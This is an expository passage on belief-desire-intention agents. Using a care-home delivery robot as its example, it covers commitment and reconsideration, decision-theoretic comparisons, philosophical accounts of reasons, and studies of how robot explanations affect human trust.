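The program saves work in the next cycle. If nothing has changed, it has no new event to deal with, so it goes straight to the next action in the plan without comparing the routes again.

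Programs divide these steps differently. The basic loop that Rao and Georgeff describe generates options from a queue of events, selects some, acts, collects new events and then drops whatever it has achieved or can't achieve. They warn that an exact implementation of their theory would be useless in practice, because it would have to work out all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Practical systems choose from a library of ready-made plans instead.

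*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) describes how current languages store an intention as a stack. For the robot, "deliver the medicine" might be at the bottom, with "get through the corridor" above it and "open the fire door" at the top. The paper's version of the cycle checks the stack from the bottom. If a nurse has already given the resident the medicine, the robot can drop the whole stack without first opening the door.

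Bordini and colleagues also criticise plans that respond directly to an event, such as a plan to make tea whenever the agent is thirsty. The goal of such a plan exists only in the programmer's mind. If the care-home robot has a plan to stop when "person ahead" enters its belief base, nothing in the program connects stopping with the principle against bumps. The response also can't easily depend on whether the robot is carrying medicine or laundry. They therefore put such reactions inside the plan for a particular goal, so that every intention has a stated goal.

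### Turning a decision tree into possible worlds

Rao and Georgeff also show how beliefs, desires and intentions relate to the decision trees of decision theory. A decision tree has decision nodes, where the agent chooses, and chance nodes, where the environment determines what happens. To remove a chance node, they make a copy of the tree for each possible outcome. They repeat this until no chance nodes are left. Each resulting tree is a possible world with its own probability.

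For the care-home robot, a trip down the short corridor has a 4% chance of causing a bump, and a trip down the long one has a 1% chance. If these chances are independent, there are four worlds, one for each combination of which trips would cause a bump.

| Where a trip would cause a bump | Probability | Penalty for short corridor | Penalty for long corridor | Penalty for nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
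| Neither corridor | 95.04% | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Short corridor only | 3.96% | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| Long corridor only | 0.96% | 0 | 102 | 20 |
| Both corridors | 0.04% | 100 | 102 | 20 |

The probabilities represent the robot's beliefs, and the penalties represent its desires. A deliberation rule then selects a course of action. If the rule is to minimise the average penalty, the robot takes the long corridor, as before. The same worlds, with the other two branches removed, represent its intentions. The robot can't choose the best branch in each world, because it doesn't know which world it is in.

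When a designer has no good figures for probabilities and penalties, Rao and Georgeff drop the numbers and record only which worlds the agent considers possible, wants and intends. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The care-home robot believes that the long corridor takes 6 minutes, since this is true in all four worlds. It believes neither that the short corridor is safe nor that it is dangerous. Without numbers, the world with a probability of 0.04% counts as much as the one with 95.04%.

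### Keeping goals consistent with beliefs

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives rules for how these sets of worlds should relate to one another. Time branches within each world, with a branch for each thing the agent could do. "Optional" means something holds on at least one branch, and "inevitable" means it holds on all of them. The symbol ◇ means "at some time", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". BEL stands for belief, INTEND for intention, and GOAL for the desires the agent has chosen to pursue, which must be consistent with one another.

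| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ) | Whatever the agent believes is also one of its goals |
| Strong realism | GOAL(optional ◇φ) → BEL(optional ◇φ) | The agent has a goal only if it believes it has a way to achieve it |
| Weak realism | GOAL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ) | The agent has no goal that it believes to be out of the question |

Realism, the rule that whatever an agent believes is also one of its goals, comes from the logic in Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990). In this logic, an agent's goals are whatever is true in all the worlds it has selected from those it considers possible, including facts it can't change. A robot that believes the long corridor takes 6 minutes therefore has this as a goal, which sounds absurd. To pick out what the agent is trying to achieve, Cohen and Levesque add the condition that the agent believes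 it isn't true yet. Meyer and colleagues call Cohen and Levesque's rule "strong realism", which can be confusing.

The other two rules differ over a goal such as "the medicine arrives within 5 minutes and nobody is bumped". In two of the four worlds, taking the short corridor would cause a bump, and the other options are always late. Strong realism forbids this goal because no branch in those two worlds achieves it. Weak realism allows it because the robot doesn't believe it is impossible. Weak realism seems better suited to a robot that has to try things that might fail. Rao and Georgeff came to think that different agents need different rules, and described twelve possible systems.

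### Effects that the agent doesn't intend

A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that this always hurts, but they don't intend to be in pain. The difference matters because agents look for ways to bring about what they intend. If the patient intended the pain, they would refuse an anaesthetic. Likewise, the care-home robot may believe that its motor always makes a noise in the corridor. If it intended the noise as well as the delivery, it would look for another way to make a noise when the motor ran silently.

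In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent keeps an intention as a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. Their full definition also lets the agent drop the goal for some other specified reason. A patient who expects a filling to hurt will stop expecting pain if the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic, but will still want the filling, so the patient never intended the pain.

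This doesn't help with a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff want a solution that works however persistent the belief is. They require a matching goal world for every world that the agent considers possible, but they also allow extra goal worlds that match none of these. In one of the extra worlds, the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. Pain then doesn't occur in every goal world, so it isn't a goal. However, this means that some of the agent's goal worlds are ones it believes can't happen. In their logic, an agent also still intends every logical truth, such as "the door is either open or not open".

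Cohen and Levesque also require the agent to believe that it will achieve the goal through its own action. By that definition, if the care-home robot handed the medicine to a nurse, it wouldn't intend the resident to get the medicine, because the nurse would complete the delivery. Meyer and colleagues report a looser definition by Sadek and Bretier for such cases, in which it is enough for the agent's action to lead someone else to achieve the goal.

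### How long to stay committed

Rao and Georgeff define three kinds of commitment by what makes an agent give up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives it up if it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent gives it up if it has succeeded or no longer has the goal. All three definitions have the same form, in which U means "until":

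INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U *stop*)

For blind commitment, *stop* is BEL(φ). For single-minded commitment it is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), and for open-minded commitment it is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ), where ∨ means "or".

Suppose the care-home robot intends to deliver the medicine and, to do so, intends to drive down the short corridor. Halfway down, it detects a person. It can brake without giving up either intention, but what it does next depends on its commitment.

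| Commitment | Person ahead, with room to pass | Person blocks the corridor for good | Nurse cancels the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps to the corridor | Keeps to the corridor | Delivers anyway |
| Single-minded | Keeps to the corridor | Looks for another route | Delivers anyway |
| Open-minded | Looks for another route if the principle against bumps now rules this one out | Looks for another route | Stops the delivery |

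Because of strong realism, the open-minded robot gives up on getting through a blocked corridor. If it no longer believes that it can get through, it can no longer have that as a goal.

Single-minded commitment is unsuitable for the delivery, since the robot would bring medicine that nobody wants. It is also doubtful for the corridor, because a 20% risk of bumping into the person doesn't make the trip impossible, so the robot would keep going. Rao and Georgeff suggest combining open-mindedness about ends with single-mindedness about means. The robot would then drop the cancelled delivery, but it would still need an override that responds to its principles to deal with the risk to the person in the corridor.

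Another rule requires an agent to give up every intention eventually, so that it can't put things off for ever. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent that follows this rule will eventually believe that it has achieved what it intended. They don't prove that the belief will be true, and a robot could come to believe it had made a delivery by wrongly recording one. The rule also doesn't suit a standing commitment such as avoiding bumps, which the robot should never give up. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting the rule to intentions to perform actions.

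The branching futures solve another puzzle, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised with a story about a girl called Little Nell. Nell is in mortal danger, and an agent intends to rescue her. Because of this intention and its trust in its own abilities, the agent believes that she will be safe, so it concludes that she doesn't need rescuing and drops the intention. If the agent believes only that she is safe on some branch, it still has a reason to follow that branch.

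OASIS, the air-traffic system for Sydney airport that Rao and Georgeff describe, used single-minded commitment. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind. In 1995 it was on trial there with live radar data. One agent worked out the best landing order and a landing time for each aircraft. It kept to that schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent didn't calculate a new order, even though a different one might have been slightly better.

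### How often to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off by simulating agents in a version of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. As Cariani describes the experiments, a cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold one only after completing its current plan, and a third kind after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did best when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

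A rough calculation for the care-home robot shows why. Suppose each comparison of its options takes 5 seconds, and when a plan becomes useless, the robot keeps following it until the next comparison. The table gives the time it loses in 1,000 seconds.

| | Compares every 100 seconds | Compares every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One plan fails in 1,000 seconds | 50 comparing + 50 on a useless plan = 100 | 250 comparing + 10 on a useless plan = 260 |
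| One plan fails every 100 seconds | 50 comparing + 500 on useless plans = 550 | 250 comparing + 100 on useless plans = 350 |

A robot that uses a fixed interval needs to know how fast its surroundings change, but this varies in a care home, where the corridors may be almost empty at night and crowded at mealtimes. The timing also doesn't depend on what has happened. It makes no sense to compare routes again after 20 seconds if nothing has changed, or to wait for the next comparison after the camera has detected somebody.

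### A robot that saved neither

Reconsidering can do harm even when it takes almost no time. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that predicts the consequences of its own actions and those of other robots. It sometimes put itself in danger to protect another robot, which stood in for a person. They also tested it with two of these stand-ins, both heading for a hole. According to the magazine Elektor, it saved one in some runs and occasionally both, but in several runs it went back and forth between the two and saved neither. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes the "really great dithering" in one of these failures and shows it happening.

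A likely cause is that the robot kept comparing its options without committing to any of them. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield explains that the robot simulates each possible next action and chooses between them by fixed rules for minimising harm. When two other robots are in almost equal danger, a small movement or a slight error in the simulation can reverse the result. If the rescuer then compares its options again and has no reason to keep to its earlier choice, it turns round.

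The trials alone don't establish this explanation. A robot that was too slow could also lose both of the others, although this wouldn't explain why it went back and forth. A simple test of the explanation is to let the robot switch only if the other option is better by some margin. Suppose it estimates its chance of saving either robot at about 50%, with random errors of a few percentage points. If it always heads for the one with the higher estimate, it may turn round repeatedly. If it needs an advantage of 10 points to switch, it will probably keep going towards one of them, and its chance of saving that one will rise as it gets closer.

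Better predictions might also have stopped the dithering. If the simulation had included the time lost by turning round and the chance that the rescuer would turn round again, it would usually have favoured the robot that the rescuer was already heading for. A rescuer that commits to a choice gets much of this benefit without the extra calculation.

### A cheap test for reconsidering

An override has to take less computation than the deliberation it is meant to save. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who created Tileworld, used one that took very little: their agent reconsidered if a new hole was worth more than its current target by a set number of points. In the fuller of their two methods of deliberation, the agent also considered distance. It divided a hole's points by its own distance from the hole plus twice the distance of each tile it needed to push there. Suppose the current target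 is worth 12 points, is 4 steps away and needs two tiles that are each 1 step from it. Its value is 12 / (4 + 2 + 2) = 1.5. If a new hole is worth 14 points but is 20 steps away and needs two equally close tiles, its value is 14 / 24, or about 0.6. With an override threshold of 1 point, the agent would deliberate about the new hole and reject it.

Cariani objects that this test is too closely tied to one game. A test that compared how desirable the agent's options are overall would save nothing, because deliberation already makes that comparison. Another approach treats reconsidering as reasoning about whether to reason. One such program for Tileworld estimated the value of deliberating from the agent's average distance to the squares on the grid and the number of new holes. Cariani thinks these are rough cues from the surroundings, and that calling their use a higher level of reasoning explains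 little.

Cariani's own proposal is to compare options one factor at a time, using only factors that the agent can check at almost no cost. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one factor *i*,

*d*ᵢ(alternative) − *d*ᵢ(current plan) > *τ*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ measures how good an option is on factor *i*, and *τ*ᵢ is the threshold for that factor. The agent compares only options for the same decision, such as which route to take.

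Suppose the care-home robot checks arrival time and the risk of a bump, with thresholds of 3 minutes and 10 percentage points. After 1 minute in the short corridor, it detects someone ahead. The risk of driving on is now 20%, compared with 1% in the long corridor, so the robot deliberates again. Driving on has an average penalty of 20 points. If it goes back and takes the long corridor, the medicine arrives after 8 minutes, for a penalty of 7. Waiting is better than either. The robot is 1 minute from the resident and has 4 minutes left before its deadline, so it can wait up to 3 minutes for the person to leave the corridor and still be on time.

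This test can miss a good alternative. A route that is 2 minutes faster and 9 percentage points safer doesn't reach either threshold, though the two advantages together might justify a change. The test can also cause needless deliberation about an option that is much better in one respect and terrible in another. Any test that takes little computation will make some mistakes like these, and Cariani has not yet compared this one with other tests in simulations.

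### Whether decision theory makes intentions redundant

A decision theorist might say that the robot doesn't need intentions. It could use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, and the probability and reward of each result. Solving an MDP produces a policy, which here means a table of the best action for every state, not a general intention as it does for Bratman. A robot with such a table never has to decide whether to reconsider. If a person appears, the robot is in a new state and looks up the action for that state.

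Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to translate between the two. To get a plan from a policy, they start from the current state and follow the policy, assuming each action has its most likely result. They stop at a state that is better than those around it. That state becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it form the plan.

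One way to get a policy from a plan is to give the states along the planned path rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, and then run a standard algorithm that spreads these values to the other states. The policy is usable before the algorithm finishes, but it is crude. Until then, a robot that leaves the planned path will head straight back to it, even if there is a quicker way to the goal.

Simari and Parsons also prove that a BDI agent's plans agree with the best policy if the agent always selects the best intention and the best plan for it, and breaks ties in the same way. This condition is hard to meet. A BDI agent normally selects a goal before planning how to reach it, but to know which goal is best, it would already need to know how much effort each plan would take and how likely each is to succeed. Translating all of an agent's possible plans into a complete policy would also take at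 least as much computing as solving the MDP directly.

A robot that already has a policy giving the best action in every state therefore doesn't need intentions to choose its actions. Few robots could have such a policy, because it would have to cover too many states. With 100 possible positions and twenty yes-or-no facts about its surroundings, the care-home robot would have more than 100 million. In earlier experiments, Simari and Parsons found that MDP agents did better than BDI agents on tasks small enough to solve exactly, but that BDI agents did better than approximate MDP solutions on some larger tasks, including a simplified Tileworld.

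Simari and Parsons suggest combining the two methods by grouping states together. A BDI plan could specify which rooms to go through, and a separate policy could cover the movements within each room, which is a much smaller problem. The care-home robot could then commit to a corridor and still respond to every step a resident takes in it. Simari and Parsons showed only that this was possible in theory and had not yet tested it.

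## Giving reasons for what the robot did

Suppose the care-home robot's camera freezes on a picture of the short corridor when it was empty. The camera now reports "nobody" on every trip, and the program doesn't check for a frozen picture. When a nurse asks for a delivery, the robot puts the risk of a bump in the short corridor at 0.5%, as it would after any "nobody" report. Under its penalty weights, that makes the short corridor the best route, so the robot goes that way and bumps into a resident.

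The manager asks why the robot went that way. It can answer that the corridor was almost certainly empty and that medicine ought to arrive within 5 minutes. The manager might take this to mean that the trip fitted the robot's beliefs and principles, that the robot made the trip because of them, or that the trip was right. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

### Doing the right thing for another reason

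In philosophy, a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason is a consideration on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is then her motivating reason, even though the reduction in obesity is a good reason to introduce the tax.

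Something similar can happen in a robot. Suppose a programmer has left a test setting on that always sends the robot down the short corridor. On some days its beliefs and principles also favour that corridor, but the robot would have gone that way whatever it believed.

| Trip down the short corridor | Fits the beliefs and principles | Made because of them | Right, given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
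| Camera works, corridor is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera works, corridor is empty, test setting picks the route | Yes | No | Yes |
| Camera has frozen, a resident is there | Yes | Yes | No |
| Camera wrongly reports a person, test setting picks the route | No | No | Yes |

Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, hold that a robot is ethical only if its actions conform to ethical norms and result from a process that morally obligates the robot to perform them. The frozen-camera trip meets the second requirement, but the trips made by the test setting don't, even though nobody gets hurt. If the robot put its answer together afterwards from its belief base and list of principles, the answer would sound equally good in the first three cases.

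### Justified or only excused

*Being Fully Excused* describes the standard distinction in moral philosophy between justification and excuse, which J. L. Austin's essay "A Plea for Excuses" made prominent. An action is justified if moral reasons supported it well enough that it wasn't wrong. If the action is merely excused, it was still wrong, but the agent isn't to blame for it.

The resident in the corridor was a normative reason not to go that way, but the robot had no information about the resident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Judith Thomson's example of this problem, in which someone flips a light switch at home and, by an extraordinary coincidence, causes a flash of lightning in the neighbour's house that badly burns the neighbour. Thomson thinks the person ought not to have flipped the switch. Many others find this hard to accept, because nobody could have foreseen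 the harm. Perspectivists therefore hold that only facts within an agent's perspective affect what it ought to do, while objectivists count all the facts.

The best route for the robot is the one with the lowest average penalty, and which route that is depends on whose information we use.

| Information used | Risk in the short corridor | Short corridor | Long corridor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
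| The robot's own beliefs | 0.5% | **0.5 points** | 3 points | 20 points |
| The camera has frozen | 4% | 4 points | **3 points** | 20 points |
| A resident is in the corridor | 20% | 20 points | **3 points** | 20 points |

A perspectivist who counts only the robot's beliefs would use the first row and call the trip justified. An objectivist would use the last row and say that the robot was at best excused. Littlejohn (2018), in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*, supports the objectivist answer by arguing that an action is justified if it violates no norm, so if norms are objective, justification is too.

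On that view, whether the trip was justified depends largely on how the builder words the norm. A bump violates "nobody ought to be bumped into" whatever the robot believed. But the robot conformed to "take no route with an estimated risk above 2%", and if that were the only norm, the trip would be justified. Perspectivists argue for the second kind of norm on the grounds that a norm is supposed to guide the agent, and a robot can't be guided by the presence of someone it can't detect.

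Perspectivists disagree about what an agent's perspective includes. Some include whatever the agent was in a position to know. On that view, if the robot had stored 500 identical pictures, the verdict in the second row would apply, because the robot could have worked out that the camera had frozen.

For the care home, "excused" seems a better description of the trip than "justified". The robot chose sensibly given its beliefs, and it would be a mistake to change how it weighs risk against delay because of this bump. But calling the trip justified would suggest that nothing went wrong, when a simple check for identical pictures could have prevented the bump. A manager could also accept both verdicts by distinguishing two senses of "ought". The robot ought to have taken the long corridor given all the facts, but the short one given its beliefs, and the second sense is the one that matters for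 whether it chose rationally.

### What to put after "because"

Othello kills Desdemona because he believes Iago's lie that she has been unfaithful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her supposed infidelity motivates him, while the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Othello thinks about Desdemona's conduct, not his own state of mind. Likewise, the robot's program compares routes using the statement that the corridor is probably empty, not the fact that it has stored this statement.

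After the collision, though, the robot can't truthfully say that it took the corridor "because it was empty". The philosopher Peter Unger pointed out that it is odd to say that someone's reason was that the store was going to close, and then add that it wasn't. Some philosophers hold that a false proposition can be a reason, while others say that the agent had only an apparent reason. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, argues that a speaker may use "because" either to explain an action by a supposed fact or to express the belief on which they acted. Freitag takes the second use as evidence that reasons are mental states, now a minority view.

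The robot can avoid the dispute by saying "the camera detected nobody", which gives the source of its belief. This answer is true, explains the choice, and directs an engineer to the camera. Before a trip, "the corridor is empty" may be more useful, because a nurse who can see a resident there can correct the robot.

The frozen camera also causes a problem that no one would ask about, because on about 80 trips in 100 the corridor really is empty and all goes well. The robot is then like someone who leaves on time for an appointment because a stopped clock happens to show the right hour. Some philosophers think a fact can guide us only if we know it, and not if we merely believe it. If they are right, the fact that the corridor was empty never guided the robot, even on its good trips. The robot would bump into someone on about 4 trips in 100, while expecting to do so on about 1 in 200.

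### Reasons that everyone could act on

A reason can also be true and still be a bad one. A shoplifter may be quite right that nobody is watching. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, propose a test for such cases, based on Kant's ethics. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. An agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that the following is physically possible:

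C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x))

Here *a* is the agent, C stands for its reasons and A for its action. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∀x means "for every agent x", and ⇒ means that the agent treats the reasons as sufficient for the action. The formula means that the agent's reasons still apply and it acts on them, even though everyone else with those reasons acts the same way.

In their example, a customer steals a watch from an open display because the customer wants a new watch and can get away with taking one. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would put its watches under glass and install a security system. The theft fails the test because the customer could then no longer get away with it, which was one of the reasons for stealing.

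Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use an ambulance to show that the test depends on facts. Suppose the ambulance's rule is to use its siren and lights whenever they would get it there sooner. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then save no time. Evidence that drivers would react this way is evidence that the rule is unethical. If a care-home robot's rule were to play an "urgent" chime on every trip to clear the corridor, the rule would fail the test for the same reason.

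One objection is that an agent can pass the test by describing its reasons narrowly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren without an emergency, because traffic is making the driver late for an appointment with the boss. This happens so rarely that sirens would still work if every driver in that position did the same. With enough detail, almost any misuse could pass. Hooker and Kim reply that the description must be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren to collect the kids from day care on time, the real reason is that being on time is important, which fails the test.

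This reply works only if someone can find out the agent's actual reasoning, a task Hooker and Kim leave to people. This may be easier with a robot than with a driver, because an engineer can run the program in many situations and record when it plays the chime. But Hooker and Kim don't think machines have the autonomy needed for obligations of their own, so they regard the programmer as the agent, and the reasons to examine are then the programmer's. The reply also doesn't rule out a driver who really would misuse the siren only for the boss.

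Hooker and Kim add a principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with what other people have decided to do for coherent and ethical reasons, unless they have given informed consent. They apply it to a patient who refuses a medicine that would make them more comfortable. An earlier system by Anderson and Anderson, which learned from ethicists' judgements, would not notify a supervisor, on the grounds that this would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because notifying a supervisor goes against the patient's wishes but doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. But if the institution withdraws privileges after a refusal, it needs the patient's informed consent beforehand.

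The autonomy principle depends only on what is possible, which is a weakness when the issue is risk. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who can avoid a pedestrian only by braking hard in front of a car that is following closely. Braking respects the other driver's autonomy because the car behind might stop in time, "even if this is improbable". By the same reasoning, the care-home robot could enter the corridor whether the risk of bumping the resident was 0.5% or 20%, because the resident might avoid a bump in both cases. Only their third principle, which requires the agent to maximise expected utility, would distinguish the two risks.

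None of these principles requires the agent's beliefs to be true. Kim and colleagues say that the reasons need not even seem good to anyone else, as long as they are coherent enough to explain the choice. Every robot could follow the rule "If the camera reports nobody and medicine is due, take the short corridor", but it still led to the bump.

### "Why this instead of that?"

To give its reasons, a robot also needs a way to select them from everything it believes and wants. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a method that uses a tree of goals and plans, with the main goal at the top and single actions at the bottom. Some goals require every branch below them, and others require only one.

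In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, which the agent can get only with a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has better free coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is there. A shop sells good, expensive coffee. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks the agent why it took its own card.

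The program starts at that action and works up the tree. First it collects the goals above the action, skipping those that merely offer a choice, since "get kitchen coffee" is more informative than "get coffee". Next it collects beliefs, including the conditions that made the action and the branches above it possible, and the conditions whose absence ruled out other branches. It omits conditions that an earlier step in the same plan brought about. Finally, it finds branches the agent could have taken but didn't, and reports that the agent preferred the one it took. Winikoff calls these preferences "valuings". The answer contains six factors if Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money.

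Now suppose the question is, "Why did you take your own card *instead of* your colleague's?" The program finds the lowest goal above both actions, which is to get a staff card. Whatever led the agent to that goal applies equally to both cards, so the program leaves it out.

| Factor | Kind | In the answer to "instead of your colleague's"? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants kitchen coffee | Desire | No, either card would serve this goal |
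| It has its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Belief | No, this is true of either choice |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | No, this only helps to explain why it chose the kitchen |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No, this also explains only the choice of the kitchen |

The program also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about this step found the earlier ones unsurprising. If the question doesn't mention an alternative, the program finds every action that could have replaced this one, works out an answer for each, and combines the answers.

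How much shorter the answer gets depends on the alternative. By the same rules, the answer to "Why did you take your own card instead of going to the shop?" would keep all six factors, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels. The program compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every alternative to it. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length.

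The preferences are the weakest part of these answers. If the care-home robot explained why it took the short corridor instead of going to the nurse, it would say it preferred the corridor, but not that its builder had set a bump at 100 points. Winikoff notes that a designer can add such values to the tree. The method also infers a preference whenever the agent passed over an open branch. If the program takes the first plan on a list, it has no such preference, so the designer must mark the choice in the tree as ordered.

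### What people made of the answers

Winikoff then ran an online survey and received 161 responses. Of the respondents, 131 passed an attention check, and the 104 of them who also gave consistent answers about trust were included in the analysis. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and the third got none. In one scenario, the robot mixes the batter by hand. The full explanation includes two goals and the lack of a mixer, while the contrastive one is "I did this because I do not have a mixer."

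Contrastive answers led to higher trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating for contrastive answers was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, while both medians for full answers were between 3 and 3.2. In the first two pancake scenarios, people who got contrastive answers were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who got none. In one, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, a drone heads for a charging station.

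Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. Yet when participants compared full and contrastive explanations directly, they preferred the full ones in two scenarios, one with a pancake robot and one with a drone. In both, the contrastive explanation left out facts that mattered. Because the alternative was to toss the pancake, the robot's explanation mentioned only that it had a spatula, and not that the first side was ready. The drone's explanation omitted its low battery. A contrastive explanation is useful only if it addresses the alternative the listener has in mind, so Winikoff recommends letting people name it.

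The evidence for higher trust is moderate. Each group had only about 35 people, and if the kind of explanation made no difference, a gap as large as the one for the drone would still occur about 4% of the time. In two drone scenarios, the full explanation also gave the drone's task as guiding a responder when it was delivering supplies, which may have lowered trust for reasons other than length. More importantly, the machines in these scenarios were meant to be trustworthy, so the survey doesn't show whether either kind of explanation would help someone notice a frozen camera, when they should trust the robot less.

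### When an explanation is worth giving

A robot that explained every movement would soon annoy people. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* reports a survey on when people want explanations and what they want them to include. The 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one scenario, a user asks it to load used cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

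Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. For someone with an even chance of wanting one, one extra point raises the chance to 77%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.6. The interval may be too narrow, because the analysis used 120 answers from only 33 people, and one person's answers are likely to resemble each other.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
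|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

The low rating for goals makes sense, since the user had given the robot its goal and didn't need to hear it again. In the dishwasher example, the key circumstance is that the door is closed and the robot can't open it while holding cups. The low rating also fits Winikoff's method, which omits goals that both alternatives would serve. It suggests that the manager would learn much more from "the camera reported nobody" than from "I was delivering medicine".

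The researchers turned these findings into two algorithms for Jason, the BDI language that runs Hermes. For each action, the first algorithm keeps a list of the actions that people expect to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it. The second algorithm collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the larger plans behind it, then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of those conditions. The robot can then explain, for example, that the dishwasher door is closed and that it is going there to open it. The researchers tried the algorithms in a simulated household but not yet with users.

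The list is limited because it records only sequences of actions. Once the care-home robot had explained why it entered the short corridor after collecting medicine, it would treat that step as expected. It would then enter without explanation even if a resident were standing there in full view, which is when a nurse would most want to know why.

### Explanations that reveal a principle

An explanation that mentions the principle behind a robot's action can also help people predict what the robot will do next. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, built a system that generates such explanations. A user asks why the robot's plan includes one action rather than another and names an ethical principle. The system searches for a plan that includes the user's alternative and satisfies the principle.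 If there is none, it drops the principle, finds a plan with the alternative and explains why that plan is impermissible.

They tested the explanations on 300 people and analysed 245 responses, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Participants first read the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one. They also read a robot's verdict, with an explanation based on one of three principles.

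| Principle | Verdict on pulling the lever | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Pulling a lever is not inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Saving five lives is better than saving one |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | The man's action would cause a death |

Three of the six groups also read the robot's verdict on leaving the lever alone. Everyone then read a second dilemma, in which the man can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge, and predicted the robot's verdict.

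People who had read the utilitarian explanation were significantly more likely to expect the robot to permit pushing than people who had read either of the other explanations. The comparison with deontology is the most informative because, among people who read only about pulling the lever, both groups had seen the same verdict, so their different predictions must have come from the reasons. The longer, contrastive explanations had somewhat stronger effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people given the shorter explanations may work out the missing half for themselves. They also caution that they tested only simple principles and one pair of dilemmas.

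Such predictions matter in the care home because the penalty weights and the 2% filter often produce the same route, so staff can't tell which rule the robot has just by watching it. If the robot mentions the 2% limit in its explanation, they can predict that it will go to the nurse once both corridors exceed that limit. They couldn't predict this from "I preferred the long corridor."

### Explaining a failure

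*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on how people respond when a robot violates a norm. Justifications, which name the norms and values that an action upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations that gave only the robot's reasons for acting. They worked even on people who disagreed with what the robot had done. If the care-home robot delivered medicine late, it would probably do better to say that the corridor was busy and that it shouldn't bump into anyone than to mention only the busy corridor.

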